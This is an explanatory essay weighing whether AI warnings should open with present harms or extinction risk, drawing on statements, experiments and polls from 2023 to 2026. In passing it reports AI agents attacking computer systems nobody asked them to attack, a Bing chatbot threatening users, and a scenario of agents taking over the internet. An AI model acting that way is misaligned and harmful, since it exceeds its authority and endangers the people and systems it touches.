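# Whether warnings about AI should lead with near-term harms or extinction risk

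## The dispute over what a warning about AI should put first

People who warn the public or lawmakers about artificial intelligence can describe two broad kinds of danger. Near-term harms are damage that AI already does or could soon do, such as biased decisions, job loss, fraud, deepfakes and harm to children. Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Many writers prefer the wider term existential risk, which also covers an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance if people survived but never regained control of their future. Most warnings have room for both dangers, but researchers and campaigners disagree about which one should open a speech or a meeting with a legislator.

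A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message presents as the reason to care. The lead is the frame a message opens with. A near-term lead might be, "Police are arresting innocent people because a face-recognition program picked them out." An extinction lead might be, "Companies are racing to build AI that they may be unable to control, and it could kill everyone." The same speaker could believe both and follow either with a request for the same law.

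### Three questions that people run together

Which risk is greater depends on how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Which deserves more money, staff and legislative time also depends on urgency and on whether anyone can yet do something useful. Which risk a message should open with depends largely on the audience and on what the speaker can honestly say.

A danger can be enormous without getting most of policymakers' attention or coming first in a warning. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* advises policymakers to spend most of their time and energy on more urgent risks, while still taking care to understand the existential threat. Similarly, someone who thinks extinction is the gravest danger might open with deepfakes because that topic is more likely to get them a meeting.

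*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some evidence about what divides people on the size of AI's risks. It used a group of language models to extract the chains of reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI drawn by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and checked whether one person could hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk, compared with 37% of pairs on jobs and 26% on human relationships. Disagreements over existential risk and jobs came mostly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, while values and definitions mattered more for relationships. One podcast's guests are an odd sample, and two human coders checked the extraction for only thirty speakers, so the contrast between topics is more reliable than the exact percentages. The results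 suggest that better evidence could narrow the dispute about the size of the risks, but it would not settle which risk a warning should put first.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The best-known warning that leads with extinction is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published it on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

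Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories among executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared that prize and led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed, nor had any other leader from Meta, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories also included people outside computing, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the US congressman Ted Lieu.

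The sentence names only extinction because, according to the Center's preamble, people were already discussing many AI risks but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The sentence was meant to make that easier and to let worried experts see how many others shared their concern. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for industry figures who had voiced such fears only in private. Keeping it short also helped to gather signatures from people who disagreed about the details. Hendrycks did not want to list 30 possible interventions, because a long list "dilutes the message".

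The 22-word sentence asks for "a" global priority, so it does not claim that extinction outranks every other harm. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing. A week later, its newsletter listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization as further risks. The Center also backed a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, to make developers legally liable for harms their systems cause. But the only AI risk the sentence itself mentions is extinction, so people who read nothing else did not see these qualifications.

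### What the AI ethics researchers objected to

AI ethics researchers study the harms of present systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Their objection predates the statement. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, which cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models known as "Stochastic Parrots". Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. As quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

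The criticism spread after the May statement. In June, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Price (2024) quotes its main lines to answer them in *Big bang, low bar*. In August, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, published the fullest version of the criticism in Scientific American, titled *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. These texts contain at least four separate claims, and a person could accept some without the rest.

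One argument for leading with near-term harms is that extinction is speculative. Hanna and Bender say language models produce fluent text without understanding it, and they compare the models to the Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. They call much of the research behind grander claims "junk science". Their main examples are a 155-page Microsoft preprint that reported signs of intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI's own reports on that model, which outsiders could not check because OpenAI would not describe the training data. Their complaint about secrecy is sound, but their inference from "no understanding" to "no danger" is weaker, because a system that can plan and act could do great damage whether or not it understands anything. GPT-4 is also several generations old now. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports that Bender is still more concerned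 with immediate risks.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more careful version of the case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement came out. They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but disputed the urgency. They argued that if the signatories think current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories think the danger is further off and depends on some unpredictable scientific advance, harms already under way should come first. This argument leaves out a middle case. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped to write the statement and collect signatures, wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that many signatories feared uncontrollable AI within this decade or the next ones.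 They argued that even twenty years is little time to build global institutions.

A different claim, the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of existential risk reduces concern about near-term harms, or action on them. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, on the day of the statement, Bender tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. *Nature*'s editors likened the effect to a magician's sleight of hand. Mitchell had already made a moral objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In these texts the critics mostly assert the effect without measuring it, but researchers have since tested it in an experiment.

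The critics also hold that extinction talk serves AI companies, but they describe two mechanisms that don't fit together well. *Nature*'s editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Lazar and colleagues had nearly the opposite worry, that the executives were asking for regulation that would cement their own power. (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken in favour of government licences for makers of the largest models.) Both could happen, to different companies or at different times, but an advocate who makes the charge should know which one is meant. Brauner and Chan answered that most signatories, themselves included, were academics with no job in the industry. This fairly answers the suggestion of a ploy, but not the point that a sincere warning can be good for business. In 2026 the charge returned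 as a dispute over whether such warnings are a sales pitch.

Finally, the critics say that the extinction frame hides who is responsible. The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Hanna and Bender's article links nearly every harm to someone responsible, such as an employer whose management software underpays workers or a studio boss who wants to own an actor's likeness forever, whereas the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" identifies no one. Lazar and colleagues made the same point, and added that a reckless or malicious human with AI's help will probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and do it earlier. Unlike the complaint about speculation, this objection would hold even if extinction were likely. It is also the easiest to address, because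 a speaker can open with extinction and immediately name the companies.

### Price's reply to *Nature*

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge and Bonn, replied to *Nature* twice. In the first reply, *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) accused the editors of assuming that people cannot worry about two things at once. The second, longer reply relies on a rule of risk management that Price calls "big bang, low bar": the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

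The rule rests on average expected losses. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing eight billion people comes to 800,000 deaths on average, so even a very unlikely catastrophe can outweigh a smaller loss that is certain. Price uses commercial aviation to suggest how low the acceptable risk might be. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable chance of a species-ending accident. NASA's managers said they were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 Space Shuttle launches, but its engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. In 1986 *Challenger* exploded after managers overruled the engineers who had warned against launching.

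Price concludes from this that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to set extinction aside. They have to be extremely sure, and Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have been. Emergency rooms use similar reasoning when they test many healthy people with chest pain, because sending home one heart-attack patient is so much worse than a wasted test. A standard objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that this rule lets anyone halt anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that the objection has force for tiny probabilities but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny".

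That last step relies on expert estimates that Hanna and Bender would not accept. Even so, the reply seriously weakens the inference from "speculative" to "ignore it", though it has much less to do with the other three claims. If talk of extinction did reduce people's protection from present harms, the same calculation would have to include that loss. The rule also doesn't show that extinction should come first in a message, only that it should not be ignored. Price recommends a research and policy community that works on short-term and long-term risks together, but that doesn't settle which risk a speech should open with.

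### How Vox's Future Perfect covered the split

*There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022), published in Vox's Future Perfect section, described this division before most of the public had heard of it. One set of teams worked on AI ethics, meaning privacy and bias, such as a system that refuses women the credit limits it would give to identically qualified men. Another set, at fewer labs, worked on alignment, which addresses the danger that methods of overseeing and training AI will become inadequate as the systems grow more powerful. The article appeared in August 2022, months before ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have caused the division.

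Later coverage included both sides. The podcast series *Good Robot*, on Vox's *Future Perfect* channel, has one episode on who is responsible when a robot does bad things, which is close to DAIR's complaint. Another covers the parable of the drowning child, a philosopher's argument about the duty to help strangers that inspired many of the people who now fund work on extinction risk. In 2025 Sigal Samuel responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Vox newsletter *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline* sums up Samuel's view: "AI will kill everyone" is a worldview and not an argument, and neither it nor the rival belief that AI is a normal technology is the best way to see AI. If Samuel is right, leading with extinction has a practical problem, because one opening sentence cannot include all the assumptions that make the claim plausible.

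By March 2026 the camps had changed. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) divides opinion in Silicon Valley between "accelerationists", who want AI's abilities to grow as fast as possible, and doomers. The ethics researchers belong to neither camp. Vox also discloses that one of Future Perfect's funders has a link to an early investor in Anthropic, which matters to readers who share the critics' suspicion of industry money.

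### Four positions on the opening

Some people, including Hanna and Bender, would lead with present harms because they think extinction talk is hype. The DAIR statement takes the same position. Even if an extinction message proved persuasive, people who hold this view would still reject it because they believe it is false.

Others would lead with present harms to win support for wider safeguards. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is a sceptical essay, but it argues that work on present concerns can bring different interests together and also counter longer-term existential risks. Its example is AI in a nuclear strike system, where a flawed and rather stupid program could kill millions. Someone who thinks extinction quite likely can also favour this strategy. It works only if support won by warning about deepfakes or biased software carries over to rules for the most powerful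 models.

A sceptic who doubts that AI could cause extinction and a strategist who takes that risk seriously but thinks near-term harms are more persuasive could give a legislator the same leaflet. They would answer differently if the legislator asked whether AI might kill everyone.

The case for leading with extinction is that it's what the speaker is actually worried about. The Center for AI Safety's statement worked by letting people voice a private fear in public, and Nate Soares and the campaign group ControlAI have since urged similar directness. Because candour is part of the reason for leading with extinction, a poorer score in a message test would count against doing so but wouldn't settle the matter.

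The remaining position combines the two frames. Brauner and Chan argue that present and future harms share root causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. They cite a hospital system meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending to measure need, and so directed too little care to Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. Another cause is competition with little accountability, as when Microsoft rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened its users. Independent audits and public oversight of computing power would help with both kinds of harm, though Brauner and Chan admit that the two sometimes require different work. Helen Toner and Zachary Arnold add a political reason in CSET's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground or Be Swept Aside*. They argue that while "doomers" and "ethicists" attack each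 other, technology companies and investors are preparing to fight any practical controls. The policies they think both camps could support include better measurement, independent auditing and disclosure, but people who agree on every policy could still disagree about which harm to mention first.

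## Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms or cost the speaker trust

The distraction hypothesis, that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, covers several effects. After reading about extinction, a person might worry less about biased software. An editor might drop a story on deepfakes to make room for one on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. A foundation might move a grant from an AI ethics group to a lab working on rogue AI, or a committee of lawmakers might use its only free hearing on rogue AI. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

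Claims that extinction warnings crowd out present harms or reduce trust in the speaker all depend on what would have happened without the warnings. An experiment can approximate that comparison for individuals by withholding the warning from some people at random. Nobody can do that with newspapers or parliaments, so the evidence about institutions is much weaker.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, suggest asking three questions about any claimed effect: whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. They apply these to the claim that such talk attracts investment. Funding for generative AI did grow, nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they know of no evidence that warnings caused this, and they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT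 attracted the money and the faster development then worried people. Even if warnings had brought in the money, some of it could have paid for work on current problems. The questions are useful, though the paper isn't a neutral source, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

### What Hoes and Gilardi found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in June for Study 3, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody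 took part twice.

Each study had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about existential threats from AI, one about its immediate risks, and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

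Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be. In Study 2, they therefore asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact if the outcome occurred. They used all three questions in Study 3.

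The existential headlines made people more concerned about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3, modest shifts of about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. Participants in Study 3 also answered the question on a 10-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

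The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines would lower people's ratings of immediate harms. The results were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
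| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and a few would probably reach significance by luck.

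Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one of them is significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis can fairly point to this result, since it missed the usual threshold for significance by only 0.001. But the fall didn't recur in Study 3, which had a larger sample. Study 3's published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of roughly 0.2 points to a rise of roughly 0.4, which leaves room for a small distraction effect, but not for one as large as Study 2 suggested. The studies also differed in two ways, either of which might explain the conflicting results. Each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, while people in Study 3 rated all of them, and only Study 2 included Britons.

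The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, because finding no consistent effect is weaker than showing that there is none. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance how small an effect is too small to matter, then show that the real effect is smaller. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the conclusion more carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present problems.

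People in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Some may have imagined something much milder than human extinction, or may have used the top of the scale for anything that sounded bad.

The experiments also leave a lot untested. Participants read five headlines once, whereas a real audience may hear warnings for months. Rating scales let participants call every risk serious, while someone with one free evening to volunteer has to choose a cause. And the published regressions cover only the effects of existential headlines, so they don't show whether leading with deepfakes makes listeners less worried about extinction.

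### News space, money and lawmakers' time

Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors, funders or legislators, who also have to choose which risks to focus on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but considers the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

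Some indirect evidence comes from the spring of 2023, when the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came within ten weeks. If extinction talk crowds out present harms, groups working on those harms should have received less attention over the following months.

Funding for groups working on present harms didn't obviously fall. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without giving a timetable. But grants take months to arrange, so the foundations may have made some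 of these decisions before extinction warnings became news. They might also have given more without those warnings.

Public attention to present harms also held up. Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage than before it. Google searches are harder to interpret. In a simple statistical model that controls for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk were associated with somewhat fewer about copyright and somewhat more about the Algorithmic Justice League, with no clear link for most other topics. The model assumes that no other shared influence, such as a new product or a lawsuit, drives the searches, which is very unlikely. Followers and searches also measure public curiosity rather than how much coverage editors gave each issue.

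President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on issues including deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

The British government's AI Safety Summit that November suggests that extinction warnings can crowd out present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better places to deal with bias and misinformation. They may have been right, but referring less favoured topics elsewhere is also what one would expect crowding out to look like.

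Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 article questioning whether extinction was an urgent priority, has since said he was wrong to worry that extinction warnings would distract from present harms. He thinks that worry has not held up for either individual opinion or the coalitions that lobby on policy. The safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate, he says, and he cites Biden's executive order on AI as one example.

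On balance, the evidence from 2023 counts mildly against the claim that extinction warnings crowd out attention to present harms, but can't rule it out. That evidence also predates the warnings of September 2026, which reached a far larger audience.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

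Coxon's argument in the posts was narrower than most of the headlines. Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate under competitive pressure, that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon didn't call the safety work fake.

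Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, before an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

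The essay's warning is quite different from Hubinger's. It begins with the diseases AI might cure, and the risks it lists are loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Its example of what might go wrong within six to twelve months is a swarm of agents that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even so, many commentators treated all three statements as a single prophecy of doom.

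Some politicians treated the warnings as evidence from insiders. Senator Bernie Sanders emphasised that they came from "the very people building this technology" and promised a bill to pause AI development. Such warnings are persuasive because people don't usually say alarming things about their own products. Critics replied that alarming claims help AI companies sell theirs.

### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

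Some critics doubt the speakers' motives. Others think the warnings are false, or that they do harm even if the speakers are sincere. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

The bluntest accusation is about motive. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interprets insiders' warnings as a claim that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Coxon had anticipated this accusation and wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt".

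In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) gives two main pieces of evidence against that accusation. One is that experts with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Hinton left Google to warn people, and Yoshua Bengio began warning people too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company and isn't worried.

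Company leaders also voiced these fears before they had companies. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was working outside the technology industry and took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei worried about an arms race between AI developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) dates Amodei's work on AI's risks to 2016.

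This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell shares, but weaker evidence about why a company emphasises it at a particular moment. The survey figures don't fully support Alexander's claim that independent experts are "just as concerned", because they show that many academics are worried but don't compare them with company staff. They also don't confirm Hubinger's number, which was for extinction alone and within ten years.

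Several of the September critics don't dispute that the warnings are sincere. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that people at the companies believe what they say and defends Coxon against personal attacks. Marcus objects partly to the truth of the prediction, having never seen a sophisticated account of how even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would kill every last human, and thinks that people who predict this know little about war. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) argues more optimistically that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. People who fear extinction reject this inference because they think a system could be extremely capable and still have goals that conflict with human survival.

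Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, asks why anyone assumes that the people who build AI are the best judges of what it will do to the world. Ball thinks the industry has promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. The objection also applies to Alexander's survey, because academics who build AI systems are independent of the companies but have much the same expertise. This doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, but a speaker needs to explain how AI could cause extinction rather than rely on job titles.

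The remaining objection is to the warnings' effects. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both honest and an advertisement, "intentional or not", because an AI that could end civilization could surely handle routine work such as answering emails. Marcus goes further, blaming a decade of doom talk for making the leading companies richer and more powerful. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worries that people who believe the warnings blindly will miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly argues that the warnings distract from the harms of data centres and AI weapons.

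Alexander's evidence about sincerity doesn't address these objections. If Serazio is right, even a campaigner with no shares in any AI company is giving the industry free publicity. But the evidence that warnings attract investment is thin. Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the 2023 pause letter, and Marcus says that venture capitalists add billions whenever someone predicts doom. AI systems were also becoming much more useful over the same period, which raises the same problem about causation that Swoboda and colleagues identified. Supporting the claim would require showing that investors respond to the warnings themselves and not just to better products. Albergotti's and Lennard's worry is the distraction hypothesis again, and the experiments give it little support as a claim about individual readers.

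A company leader who asks for a slowdown also faces an objection about power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. People can agree with Karpf whatever they think about extinction, and a speaker can largely meet the objection by asking for rules that outsiders write and enforce.

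None of these critics measured whether extinction warnings make people trust the speaker less. Polls taken after the September warnings recorded more fear of AI, but people can become more afraid without trusting the person who warned them. The dispute suggests that any loss of trust depends heavily on who is speaking. Company leaders have an obvious financial interest, and in focus groups their warnings failed to persuade conservatives. Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss as self-interested because resigning probably meant giving up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. An independent campaigner can answer questions about motive by disclosing who pays for the work, but must still explain why extinction is plausible.

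## How to test which message moves the public

Someone choosing an opening wants to know what listeners will think or do after hearing it. Most published figures answer a different question, because pollsters usually ask people what they already think. Researchers use five main methods:

| Method | What people do | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement poll | Say whether they agree, or how concerned they are | Whether they accept a view when asked about it | Agreeing costs nothing |
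| Issue ranking | Pick or order the issues they care about most | Salience | A low rank can hide real worry |
| Forced choice | Choose between two policies | Preference between those two | The answer depends on the alternative |
| MaxDiff | Repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set | Relative appeal | The worst message may still work, and the best may not |
| Randomised exposure | Read a message, or none, at random and then answer questions | The change the message causes | The change may fade, or never lead to action |

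Only randomised exposure, which Hoes and Gilardi used in their headline experiments, measures persuasion directly.

### Many people agree that AI could end humanity

In April 2023 YouGov, a commercial polling company, asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned, the same share as in a much larger YouGov poll days earlier that asked different questions beforehand.

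The figure is stable but hard to interpret, because naming a cause of extinction seems to create some of the concern. In the same poll, 25% were concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. When YouGov asked about human extinction without naming a cause, only 43% were concerned, so more people worried about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending for any reason.

This happens with near-term harms too. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports a March 2026 survey of 6,594 Americans. In it, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned when the question gave no cause for the job loss.

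The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that respondents who say they are concerned might mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious. It therefore asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and estimated that 72% of American adults worried only a little or not at all.

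In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) showed people the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. An estimated 59% of adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. People's average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. A speaker who relied on the average would greatly overestimate how likely many listeners think extinction is.

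YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this possibility rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after the warnings from inside Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, while 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The majority in the headline therefore depends on counting "moderate", which news organisations have some incentive to do. About half thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

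Two later polls suggest that concern about extinction doesn't replace other worries. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People could call both important, so the poll doesn't show which they would put first.

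### Few people rank AI among their top issues

A poll for the magazine The Argument measured agreement and salience in the same people. It surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Over nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or 25% of all respondents, did not name AI.

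Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. In Blue Rose's survey, AI also ranked low, at 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Both surveys predate the September warnings, which may have moved AI up the list.

These rankings are a problem for any opening about AI because they cover the whole subject, not just extinction. But a warning that leads with near-term harms can draw on people's concern about an issue that already ranks high. A warning about job losses is partly about the economy, and one about chatbots and teenagers is partly about children's safety. Extinction isn't connected to most people's existing priorities in this way.

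### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much support for a policy in a forced choice depends on the alternative. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. When the choice was between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was to allow them with safeguards, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow them.

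An advocate could honestly quote either figure for the ban, and the two would give opposite impressions. The option with safeguards also included job protections such as retraining, so the result doesn't show whether AI safety rules or help for workers persuaded people.

The institute's questions about advanced AI show a similar pattern. When asked to agree or disagree, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But in a forced choice between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, only 21% chose the ban. The ban isn't identical to the rule in the first question, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who agree with a strict rule would prefer a milder one. The institute calls its research independent, but it chose the report's title and presents the results as a mandate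 for binding rules.

Adding arguments to a question may matter less than changing the options. In 2023 YouGov randomly gave people one of three descriptions of a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question cited the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it also cited their critics.

### The test that put extinction last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared near-term and extinction messages directly. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of the 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

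They used MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages chosen at random, from which the person picked the most and least compelling. Fifteen sets of four make 60 showings, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times (60 ÷ 18), and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times. A simple score for a message is:

(times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

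The score runs from −1, if everyone always picks the message as worst, to +1, if everyone always picks it as best. For example, a message with 700 best picks and 1,050 worst picks in 3,500 showings would score −0.1.

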